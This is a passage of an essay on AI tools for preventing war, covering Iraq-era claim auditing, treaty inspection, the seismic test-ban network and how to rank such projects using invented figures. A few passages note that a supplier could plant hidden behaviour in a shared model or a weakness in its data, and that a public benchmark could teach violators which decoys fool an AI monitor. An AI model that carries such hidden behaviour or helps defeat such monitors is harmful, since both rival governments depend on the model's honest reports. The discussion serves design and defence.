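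Today's AI could do this comparison in minutes. Checking what officials said was harder. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) compared five major speeches and some other statements with hundreds of intelligence documents, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

| Public claim | Result of the comparison |
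|---|---|
| Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction | Supported, but the intelligence was wrong |
| Iraq was able to produce such weapons | Supported, but stated with too much certainty |
| Iraq had underground weapons sites that air strikes couldn't destroy | Not supported |
| Saddam Hussein was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists to attack the United States | Contradicted |

The first row shows the main limit of the method. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, reports that an earlier inquiry by the same committee found that the estimate's key judgements overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. A tool that compared speeches with the estimate would therefore have marked the central argument for war as supported. It would have needed the raw reports to detect the problem, and Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, told the Senate that members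 of Congress do not see those.

Between November 2002 and February 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections and reported no evidence of active chemical or biological weapons programmes. Crail's sources said the agencies apparently never revised their estimate in response. A system that continuously compared old judgements with new evidence could have warned Congress that the estimate was out of date, although Congress had already voted by then.

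Better checking probably would not have changed that vote. Senators could read the secret estimate, but in a later survey for The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, only 22 said they had read all 92 pages, and a former intelligence staffer put the true number below ten. Many had relied on briefings, some from officials arguing for war. A one-page list of discrepancies would have been much easier to use. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, voted against the war because of the dissents in the estimate, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. But the Senate approved the war by 77 to 23, so at least 28 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it, and Joe Biden voted for it after reading the whole document, by his own account.

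### Secrets, refusals and altered records

Secrecy gave the White House an advantage in the debate over Iraq. Rockefeller complained that the White House could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who revealed the rest risked prosecution. An AI auditor could keep the evidence secret and publish only a rating for each claim, such as "supported" or "contradicted". But even a rating can reveal too much. If a president bluffs that the United States knows where a rival's missiles are, and the auditor rates this "not supported", the rival learns that its missiles are safe. Giving such ratings first to legislators with security clearance would be safer, but those legislators could not fully explain their votes to the public.

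A government can also refuse to hand over its records. The Senate's second Iraq inquiry took from February 2004 to June 2008, largely because of disputes over its scope and access to documents and officials. AI can read documents faster than people, but it can't settle those disputes. A legislature could treat a refusal as a finding in itself, or decline to authorise force until the check is complete, but only if it is willing to confront the leader.

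*Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (PBS News, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the president declared hostilities in the American war with Iran "terminated", although his letter to Congress also made clear that the war might be far from over. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that in June official watchdogs began a review that the law requires once a conflict has lasted more than 60 days. AI could help them do that work faster. But senators didn't need AI to notice the contradictions in the administration's shifting reasons for the war, which were already frustrating them, according to *Hegseth’s conflicting statements, evasions drain lawmakers’ patience, support* (Tucker, 2026).

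Officials who expect an audit may write less down or pressure the people who write the records. Rockefeller said officials pressed analysts to link Iraq to the September 2001 attacks, and that a Pentagon office produced its own analysis when the CIA resisted. If such pressure works, their claims match the records and the audit finds nothing. A system that kept earlier drafts could at least flag a judgement that changed without new evidence.

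AI may help address accusations of bias. Republican members objected that the committee had refused to examine similar statements by the Clinton administration. When checking takes little effort, an auditor can apply the same standard to every administration and both parties. Somebody still has to set the standard, and an opponent could use ordinary errors to ruin an institution's reputation.

### The same software can watch citizens

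Software that finds contradictions in a ministry's files can also search private messages for critics, or find the official who leaked a document. This could make leaders harder to check by helping them remove people who might object to a war. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. The group campaigns on AI policy, but the concern is reasonable.

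Governments will probably build surveillance tools anyway, so an oversight project may add little to their surveillance capabilities. A central store of government records is a more specific danger, because whoever controls it could search it for disloyal staff. The oversight body should control the system, limit it to official records about particular decisions, and record every search in a log that the leader can't alter. The modest version is safer because it doesn't need a permanent store.

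### If only democracies accept the check

Autocrats are unlikely to install tools that expose their lies. In Jackson and Morelli's example, constraining only one leader can prevent a war, but it also has a drawback. The table shows the average result for each country's citizens.

| Leaders' biases | Outcome | A's citizens | B's citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3, B 3 | War | −10 | −10 |
| A 1, B 3 | A pays B | −10 | +10 |
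| A 3, B 1 | B pays A | +10 | −10 |
| A 1, B 1 | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |

If oversight lowers the bias of A's leader from 3 to 1 while B's stays at 3, there is no war, but A's citizens are no better off. They might even prefer a biased leader if B's is unbiased, because a frightening leader can extract payments. The peace is also fragile. If new technology raises the winner's spoils from 40 to 60, a leader with a bias of 3 demands nearly 17 not to attack, but the other side still offers only 10, so they fight.

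These figures may understate the effect of accountability. A leader with a bias of 1 still fights when giving in would leave the country worse off than war would. Jackson and Morelli also suggest that unbiased leaders avoid wars they are likely to lose, which could help explain why democracies tend to beat autocracies. According to some theories that Conconi and colleagues review, open debate also makes a democracy's threats and promises more believable. An independent check might have the same effect, since allies and rivals would have more reason to believe a warning that had passed it.

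The tool therefore looks more useful for stopping a democracy from starting a war of choice than for keeping the peace with an autocratic rival. It would still help in a crisis between nuclear powers if the democracy's leader were exaggerating the threat.

### Signs that oversight is failing

Developers can test the tool on old cases where both the public claims and the once-secret records are now available. Iraq is a poor test by itself, because today's models were trained on text that reveals the outcome. The tests should also include obscure cases, and cases where officials told the truth, to measure how often the tool makes false accusations.

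Once the tool is in use, auditors should record whether each finding arrives before the vote, since a correct report that arrives afterward hasn't restrained anyone. They should also count how many legislators open the findings and how many serious discrepancies the government answers. A sudden fall in written records before major decisions would suggest that officials had moved their discussions elsewhere. If nearly all the findings concern the leader's opponents, or officials who raised doubts start losing their jobs, the leader has probably taken control of the system, and the legislature should cut off the system's access to the records.

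## Speeding a tool up and getting rivals to trust and use it

An oversight tool does nothing until somebody builds it and a legislature uses it. Inspection systems and mediators must also be built and used, and a rival government has to accept them too. Building and adoption both take time, and a donor who pays to speed up the wrong step may not get the tool into use any sooner.

### Finding the bottleneck

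Suppose two rivals want an AI system to monitor each other's missile silos. A good enough model will exist in month 10, the software that connects it to satellites and inspectors will be ready in month 14, and the labelled images for training and testing it will be ready in month 24. The system needs all three, so the first working version arrives in month 24. If the rivals then test it together for three years, they will trust it in month 60.

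A donor who gets the images ready by month 8 delivers them 16 months sooner, but the system is ready only 10 months sooner because it then has to wait for the software. Paying for a better model saves no time. Cutting the joint tests from three years to two saves 12 months, two more than speeding up the images.

Technology is the bottleneck if inspectors would be using a perfect model within weeks of its release. If governments would instead spend years arguing about who may run it, better technology won't help much.

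Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up an AI application. One is to supply data and measures of success, because developers can train models on a task more easily once they can score the results. A benchmark for treaty monitoring could contain satellite images of silos and air bases with known answers, including some images with decoys and some with staged violations. It would count missed violations and false alarms separately, and its owners would keep some images secret so that developers couldn't train on them. A prize for a better benchmark might achieve more than collecting the images directly. But a state violating the treaty could use a public benchmark to learn which decoys work, and a benchmark for finding mobile launchers would pose the first-strike danger described earlier.

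Another way to speed up a tool's development is to build scaffolding, software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its task or checks its answers. For an AI crisis adviser, this could be a program that finds the original source of every claim before an official sees it. The next model may make the program unnecessary, but analysts' corrections would still be useful for training later versions.

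Once AI does much of the research, progress on a tool will depend heavily on how much computing power is devoted to it. An AI company could reserve a share of its computers for writing security patches for power grids, or for running an AI mediator that compares a million possible treaties instead of a thousand. Few donors could pay for this, so the practical step is to persuade companies and governments to set aside computing power before it becomes scarce.

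The last way to speed up a tool is to remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI, such as a confusing interface, a poor reputation or missing privacy technology. For the silo monitor, the two governments would have to agree who sees an alarm first and how quickly the host must explain it. A donor can't arrange a rival's cooperation alone, though it can build a dataset without anyone's consent.

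### How much earlier the tool would really arrive

The example assumes that nobody else would have supplied the images. If somebody else might have, the counterfactual speed-up is less than ten months. The chances below are invented.

| What would have happened without the donor | Chance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes similar images before month 24 | 30% | 10 months |
| A company makes them by month 18, but gives up if the donor arrives | 20% | 4 months |
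| A company makes them by month 14 | 30% | None |
| A new model turns out not to need them | 20% | None |

The expected speed-up is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 months. In the earlier model, that would lower the chance of war by about half a percentage point if the tool did the whole job.

The second row shows how investors can withdraw as donors arrive. If the company would also have kept the images up to date, and the donor loses interest after a year, the tool could end up worse than it would have been without the donor. Forethought notes that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough for the speed-up to matter. A successful demonstration can also attract investors. Withdrawal is probably a smaller problem for arms inspection, which has few paying customers, than for software that finds security flaws.

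A donor can gather some evidence about the chances listed in the table. Companies may reveal whether they have assigned staff and money to the problem. The donor can also check how soon similar tools appeared after earlier applicants failed to get funding. For scaffolding, the best test is to run each new model with and without it. Once the model does equally well without the scaffolding, the scaffolding no longer contributes to the speed-up.

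Some work keeps its value when models change. Forethought favours high-quality datasets over improvements designed for one model. It also favours work that will be automated late, such as experiments that take a fixed time. Collecting pictures of silos under snow takes a winter however good the model is, and a camera that must work unattended for a year needs a year-long test. An agreement about who may see an alarm is still useful after the inspectors replace the software that raises it.

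Today's network for detecting nuclear tests is based on a design from 1978, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, although the technology has changed several times since. In the 1970s, the network's designers planned to send readings by telex at about 80 bits per second. The network no longer uses telex, and *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that it now carries 36 gigabytes a day.

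### How rivals came to share a network for detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how they split along national lines over what instruments could do and how to interpret data. The Soviet side estimated that about 20 suspicious tremors a year would need an inspection, while the Americans estimated 100. Expert meetings continued until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments.

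The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Both superpowers joined, and the group had a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian scientific secretary. It designed and tested a way for countries to share seismic data, and left treaty negotiations to diplomats. It ran three large trials, mostly on ordinary earthquakes.

| Trial | Who took part | Where scientists analysed the data | What they learned |
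|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington | The final system should have one centre |
| 1995–2000 | Over 50 countries | Arlington, with visiting scientists from many countries | The prototype could become the permanent system |

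In the 1991 trial, the four centres took turns merging their results into a single list of events. The Group of Scientific Experts' report on the trial shows that India, Pakistan, China and Iran also presented their own research to the group.

For the first ten years the Soviet Union wanted to move in small, cautious steps. This changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador proposed that countries exchange full seismic recordings, which contain far more information than the brief summaries they had shared in 1984. Soviet experts also started attending technical workshops outside Geneva again.

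People outside government helped too. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed in May 1986 to set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment in July, although the Reagan administration had no interest in a test ban. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Persuading the Senate took six more years.

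A joint experiment then settled an old dispute. Some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, because its explosions produced such strong seismic waves. In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own test site while the other measured it there. The two explosions were of similar size, but a station in Norway recorded magnitude 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one, because the rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs much more of the energy. Ringdal and colleagues, who worked on the measurements, say the controversy over the size of the tests then disappeared, and they give their own method some of the credit.

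Diplomats relied heavily on the group's designs when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The treaty still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built the network anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Every country that has signed the treaty can get the raw data and the analysis, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026). Countries also use the data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to support the network even if they never expect to catch anyone cheating.

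A treaty came 20 years after the group's first meeting and 38 years after the first Geneva conference. An AI takeoff probably won't leave that much time. It is hard to tell how much of the trust came from the scientists' work and how much from Gorbachev, since there was little progress until Soviet policy changed. The technical work still mattered, because the group had a design ready when governments became willing to use it. Rivals could test an AI tool without waiting seven years between trials, but faster testing would do little to hurry a reluctant government.

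The network has not ended distrust between rivals. Trump administrations have accused China and Russia of very small nuclear tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, accepts that a very small explosion might go undetected. Inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. Kimball therefore supports letting rivals use radiation detectors to monitor each other's permitted experiments, an idea that a senior American nuclear official proposed in 2023.

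Experts are practising inspections in the meantime. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the newspaper Kommersant (2026) in November that about 250 people from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part in an exercise in Namibia. Some played the inspectors, others the inspected state or the countries that had requested the inspection. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring. Member states froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, although some equipment is reaching the end of its life.

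### What two rivals would need to trust one AI tool

An AI model is harder to trust than a seismometer, because nobody can predict all its behaviour from its parts. The two sides would have to test it together, and each should bring cases that the other hasn't seen, including attempts to fool it. They could also stage events whose details both sides know, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988.

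Testing should cover what else the tool can do. In 1989 American and Soviet physicists each used their own equipment to measure radiation from the same warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector sensed the ship's warheads from up to 70 metres away. Von Hippel and colleagues report that Soviet physicists later revealed the same system had flown over American ships armed with nuclear weapons.

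Both governments would want to read the tool's code, but they would learn little from the code alone because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training. They could agree on the training data and the exact procedure, train the model separately, and check that the results are identical. Small rounding differences can make two training runs diverge, so the procedure would have to fix the order of every calculation. This is much more realistic for a small model that only counts bombers than for a general one that can negotiate. One side could still hide a weakness in the data that both copies would share, so each side would also need to examine the data.

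The computers need checking too. Suppose A supplies 20 identical machines and has tampered with two. B picks ten at random to take apart, then chooses one of the others to use. B has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one that A tampered with. A has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting one into use without B finding the other. This works only if B's engineers can recognise tampering, which is difficult with advanced chips.

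A tool also needs a track record. If it handles 3,000 cases without a mistake, the two sides can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Treaty disputes are too rare to provide that many cases, since at 50 a year it would take 60 years. Routine work can provide them much faster. The test-ban prototype in Arlington listed 99,212 events, almost all of no military interest, which gave scientists from many countries plenty of practice in checking its results. For AI, rivals could start with something like counting fishing boats in a shared sea. But people have less reason to deceive a system that counts fishing boats, so a good record there can't replace the tests with deliberate cheating.

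People need a way to challenge the tool. Under the test-ban treaty, the organisation in Vienna supplies evidence, but member states decide whether somebody has cheated. An AI inspector could work the same way. It would show its evidence to both governments, each would have a few days to object, and human experts from both sides would review the case. Small countries that can't analyse the data themselves would need help to make use of their right to object.

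### Sharing a model, or refusing to

When both rivals rely on the same model, they can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose any given model has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a certain radar fault for an attack. If the rivals use different models whose errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 2,500, compared with one in 50 if they share a model.

With separate models rather than a shared one, the chance that at least one side gets a false warning rises from 2 to almost 4 per cent. But in nearly all those cases the other side's model gives the right answer, so a telephone call might clear up the confusion. With a shared model, both sides would get the same false warning, and a call would seem to confirm it. Separate models are therefore safer if the rivals are willing to compare results, but a shared one may be safer if they aren't talking.

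Relying on a shared supplier is another weakness. When Anthropic shut off two models worldwide in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. An inspection system should run on computers that the two sides control, with an older version in reserve, and neither side should install an update until both have tested it.

A government might reasonably refuse to use its rival's model, since the supplier could read its questions, plant hidden behaviour or cut off access during a crisis. A model from a neutral country might help, but few neutral countries can build one that matches the best American or Chinese systems. The 1991 seismic trial suggests a better way to begin. Each side could run its own model on the same data and share the answers with the other. Where the answers matched, both sides would have more reason to believe them. People would examine the evidence behind any differences, and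 each government would learn about its own model's mistakes. The rivals could move to one joint system later, as the seismologists did, or keep two as a safeguard.

### Getting governments to use the tool

A government may take years to adopt a good tool even if no rival objects. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI. It has too few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and old computer systems, and officials gain little from trying something new and risk blame if it fails. If AI progress speeds up, an agency that always adopts tools two years late will fall further behind in what it can do.

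The strongest argument for starting early in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* is that, after a long delay, a crisis may suddenly persuade leaders that they need AI, and they may then skip the testing. The essay suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom a government could borrow, along with simple rules for avoiding the worst mistakes. Hiring technical staff, organising data and making it easier to buy approved systems would make adoption both faster and safer. One reader thought the essay needed a fuller discussion of the dangers, such as governments becoming dependent on AI. It does discuss several other dangers, including that foreign governments may see American adoption as a threat and hurry to catch up.

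Newer evidence shows that adoption is growing fast but unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 American agencies in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year. Of the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. Agencies report these figures themselves, and clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the growth.

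Some of the delay comes from budgeting. American agencies start planning their spending a year and a half before the financial year begins, which is the delay that left the AI auditor in the earlier example far behind the newest models. Brookings warns that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. An inspectorate could avoid some of this delay by buying a tested system that lets it swap in newer models without starting again each time.

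The public figures include little information about intelligence or military work. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. If that pattern continues, generals will have capable AI well before the diplomats, inspectors and legislators who could help to prevent a war. Someone who wants to speed up a peacemaking tool may do more good by paying for three engineers at a foreign ministry than by improving the tool.

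Organisations can also adopt a tool before it is reliable. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already operating lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these systems are safe, although the missing information doesn't prove that they are unsafe.

| What to watch | Sign that uptake is too slow | Sign that uptake has outrun reliability |
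|---|---|---|
| Trials | Pilots end without a decision | Officials skip tests to meet a deadline |
| Everyday use | Staff turn to public chatbots because the approved tool is poor | Staff accept almost every answer and miss planted errors |
| Crisis exercises | Nobody thinks of using the tool | Leaders use it for decisions it has never faced in a test |
| Staff | Nobody at the agency can run it | Nobody can do the work when it fails |
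| Relations with the rival | One side keeps postponing joint tests | One side installs updates without repeating them |

A government can show signs from both columns at once, as the American figures suggest. Speeding everything up or slowing everything down would then make one of the problems worse. It makes more sense to finish the pilots that have passed their tests and suspend the risky uses that nobody has checked. A new tool should start with advice that people can easily verify, and take on more as its record grows. An inspection system might spend its first year only suggesting images for an analyst to check. If it did that well, it could start sending alarms to both governments. Its alarms would trigger inspections automatically only much later.

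## Comparing the candidates and choosing a portfolio

Few organisations can afford to build, test and win acceptance for every tool described so far, so most have to compare tools that act on different causes of war, become available at different times and can do different kinds of harm. Any comparison will rely on guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see which ones affect the choice.

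### Finding candidates

Sandbrink and colleagues advise governments, funders and companies to look for "risk-reducing interactions between technologies" and then try to change which technology comes first. They describe three classes of technology that can make other technologies less dangerous.

| Class | What it does | Everyday or historical example | Example for preventing war |
|---|---|---|---|
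| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology or limits its misuse | Locks that stop a nuclear weapon working without a code | AI that checks whether a rival is keeping to a limit on missiles |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the dangerous technology alone but reduces the harm | Seat belts and airbags | Early detection of an engineered disease |
| Substitute technology | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A secure command network, so that leaders needn't let local officers fire without orders |

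The classes help to find candidates, because someone who thinks only of shields and vaccines might overlook inspection. But a good candidate can still fail in use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the code locks, took years to install them despite orders, and may then have set the codes to all zeros.

In their December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues claim less for the approach than they did in the 2022 original. They call it "one lens" for generating options, which people should then weigh more broadly. In both versions, the approach depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change its arrival time, so a comparison has to estimate both.

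### Putting the guesses into one sum

The first step is to name the cause of war that a tool acts on and the person whose decision it would change. For example, an inspection system might reassure a defence minister who would otherwise build more missiles for fear that a rival is hiding some. If nobody can name such a person, the tool's effect can't be estimated yet.

The next step is to estimate the tool's value:

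score = cut in yearly risk × years of speed-up × chance that it works and people adopt it − expected harm

The cut is how many percentage points the tool would take off the yearly risk of war once the people who matter trusted it. Multiplying the cut by the speed-up gives the score, which is the fall in total hazard, as in the earlier model. With the figures used there, the chance of war falls by about four fifths of the score, but this doesn't change the ranking. All the figures below are invented.

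| Tool | Cut in yearly risk (points) | Speed-up (years) | Chance of success | Expected harm (points) | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Accountability | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Negotiation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Cyber and biological defence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Advice to leaders | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

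Extra effort would bring inspection tools forward by a long time because they have few paying customers, but their chance of success is low because two rivals must accept them. Companies already pay for forecasting and cyber defence, so extra effort brings those tools forward by only three months. This fits Nielsen's argument in *Which Future?* (2026) that markets supply safety well when failures harm customers quickly and visibly, as in aviation, but poorly when the harm is slow to appear or falls on everyone.

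The harm should be estimated as carefully as the benefit. If a company would have sold a risky crisis adviser three months later anyway, the effort adds only three months of bad advice. Suppose bad advice raises the yearly risk by 0.15 points while good advice lowers it by 0.2. With the same speed-up and chance of adoption, the harm is 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.03, which cancels three quarters of the 0.04 benefit. If better testing cut the risk from bad advice to 0.05 points, the adviser's score would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, moving it from last place to second.

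So the order of the lower four tools means little. The categories are also too broad for a final decision. Within defence, a project to help volunteers repair shared software might lower the yearly risk by only 0.1 points but bring the repairs forward by a year. It would score 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.07, far more than defence as a whole, because it doesn't duplicate work that companies are already doing.

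### What to find out first

Inspection's wide lead depends on the assumption that rivals have a 20 per cent chance of adopting it. If the chance is 5 per cent, its score is 0.3 × 2 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.01, and it falls from first place to joint last. Inspection beats accountability only if the chance is above 7.5 per cent, and it does more harm than good if the chance is below about 3.3 per cent.

The fall is steep partly because the expected harm stays at 0.02. Keeping it constant is right if the harm comes from building the tool, for example if a general could use its training images to find mobile launchers whether or not anyone signs a treaty. If the harm came only from using the tool, it would shrink with the chance of adoption, to 0.005, and inspection would tie with accountability for first place. A design without launcher images would therefore make the project less risky.

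More research on the other tools could change much less. Even if defence were certain to work, its score would rise only from 0.02 to 0.0275. A funder should therefore start by asking whether the two governments would accept inspection. Former officials from both countries could say which sites they would open and what evidence would lead them to change their military plans. A small joint trial on old satellite images would be a stronger test, because people often praise a proposal they would never use.

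Doing nothing else until the trial ends would be a mistake. Suppose the chance of adoption is equally likely to be 35 or 5 per cent, and a six-month trial would reveal which. Starting work on inspection at once, without a trial, is worth 0.10 on average. Waiting for the trial cuts the speed-up to 18 months, so inspection is worth 0.1375 if the chance is 35 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the funder can switch to accountability, which is worth at most 0.025. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.08 on average, less than starting at once. Running the trial alongside the early work is worth up to 0.11. Waiting makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with software that can find a rival's missiles.

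### What the sum leaves out

The formula scores each tool separately, but some tools depend on others. Inspectors can work only under an agreement, so the 20 per cent chance for inspection already includes the chance that the rivals sign one. If a better negotiation aid raised inspection's chance from 20 to 25 per cent, it would add 0.3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the value of inspection, which is more than the aid's own score of 0.02. But the aid would have to be ready before the talks, and a funder should count this benefit only once.

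Other tools would prevent some of the same wars. If inspection has already corrected a rival's mistaken belief about who would win, a shared forecast that would have corrected the same mistake prevents few additional wars. Adding the two tools' scores would therefore overstate their combined effect.

Accounting for cost can reverse the ranking. If the inspection project costs $50 million and the accountability project costs $5 million, inspection gains 0.002 points per million dollars and accountability gains 0.005. The accountability project is then the better use of the first $5 million, though a second project of the same kind would probably achieve less. Funding may also be less of a constraint than staff, since few engineers understand both AI and arms control.

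A single average also hides the difference between a tool with a small, reliable benefit and one that could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. Suppose a forecasting tool is equally likely to lower the yearly risk by 0.3 points or raise it by 0.2. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.05 points. If a limited trial could show which effect the tool has, and its owner could withdraw it if it raised the risk, the average reduction would be 0.15 points. This gain disappears if a government can copy the tool and keep using it after the owner withdraws it.

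Having many independent funders makes such tools more dangerous. A harmful project needs only one supporter, just as Sandberg points out that a good project needs only one funder to recognise its value. If ten funders assess a harmful project separately and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9^10). Funders can reduce this danger by sharing their assessments and by treating several refusals as evidence that they may have missed something.

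### When to drop a tool

People become attached to projects, so a funder should write down the reasons for stopping before work begins. The following rules would catch most of the problems above:

- Stop if a company or a new general model now does the job equally well, unless the project still makes the tool safer or easier for rivals to trust.
- Stop if the tool needs a rival's consent and nobody with influence in that country will discuss a trial by an agreed date.
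- Stop if the tool would help one side to destroy the other's ability to retaliate, however good its score looks.
- Pause if independent assessors can't agree whether the tool would raise or lower the risk, and nobody could withdraw it after release.
- Move the money if a new estimate puts the score below that of the next-best project, counting only the costs still to come.

The last rule can favour a disappointing project that is nearly finished. If inspection needs only $1 million more, even a small chance of success may justify spending it, and the $49 million already spent is irrelevant.

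Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025, gives similar advice on which projects to start. Qureshi favours projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to speed up dangerous AI, and that are more useful for good purposes than harmful ones. By these criteria, a fact-checking tool seems safer than one that relies on strategic planning or persuasion. Forecasting is a less clear case, because work on predicting events might also make AI better at planning.

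### How many people should work on these tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in March 2025 that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up beneficial AI applications. They thought the share could easily pass half once such applications became important. AI will do a growing part of mental work, so someone who steers it towards a useful problem may achieve far more than they could alone. They also thought many people could build separate tools side by side, whereas people who go into politics often compete for influence over the same few decisions.

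80,000 Hours is more cautious and would like perhaps a few hundred thoughtful, entrepreneurial people to enter the field. It worries that some projects will achieve little and others will do harm, but admits it may be underrating the work. One reader of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay preferred a share of about 5 per cent, partly because businesses and politicians would want many of the forecasting and negotiation tools anyway.

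The 30 per cent also includes people automating research on AI safety, detecting new diseases and using AI for philosophy, so we can't infer from it how many should work on arms inspection. For tools against war, the cautious view seems better for now. The most important uncertainty is whether rivals would use these tools, and a few dozen people with good contacts in both countries could learn more about that than thousands of programmers. If rivals seemed likely to use them, there would be a strong case for expanding quickly.

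### Whether anyone can tell which technologies protect

Every score depends on a prediction about how people will use a technology, and such predictions have often been wrong. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied, "No, it will make war impossible." In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg tells both stories while defending the strategy.

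In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a more general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI, where governments may lock in useless measures if they act too soon but leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

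In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that "protective technology" is a clear category. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike could destroy a country, but it also discourages attacks. Whether it protects people depends on which government owns it and on that government's military plans and relations with other states, all of which can change.

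Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. A technology's danger is easier to foresee when it comes from the technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. Software that finds mobile launchers, for example, is dangerous because it does what its makers intend. The effects of a general AI negotiator are harder to foresee, because a government could use it to make peace, extort a neighbour or plan a secret alliance.

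Sandberg also lists three conditions under which a technical fix is likely to work: it acts directly on the problem, people can agree whether it has worked, and it improves existing technology. Repairing a known software flaw meets all three, counting declared missile silos comes close, and an AI arbiter with the power to punish states meets none.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains Collingridge's advice to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little cost. Long lead times, large fixed costs and specialised infrastructure are among the warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct. His advice supports a trial on ten silos before a system that covers a whole country. Collingridge also thought experts working for large organisations tended to be too optimistic about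 the technology, which supports independent assessment. Nielsen similarly wants people with different backgrounds to reassess each project regularly.

Proceeding in small steps takes time, and an AI takeoff may not leave much. It also works badly when one mistake could start a war. So the predictability objection is a good reason to avoid tools that would be dangerous if the prediction were wrong, but a weaker reason to avoid repairs and inspections that people can stop.

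*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defences under light regulation, because the defences would have to work in every important field, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. This is a strong argument against using defence alone. It matters less when the aim is to lower the chance of war, since removing one cause helps even if others remain. But an attacker may switch to an undefended target, so an estimate of how much a tool cuts yearly risk should cover all the ways a war could start, not only the one the tool blocks.

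### Whether diplomacy should come first

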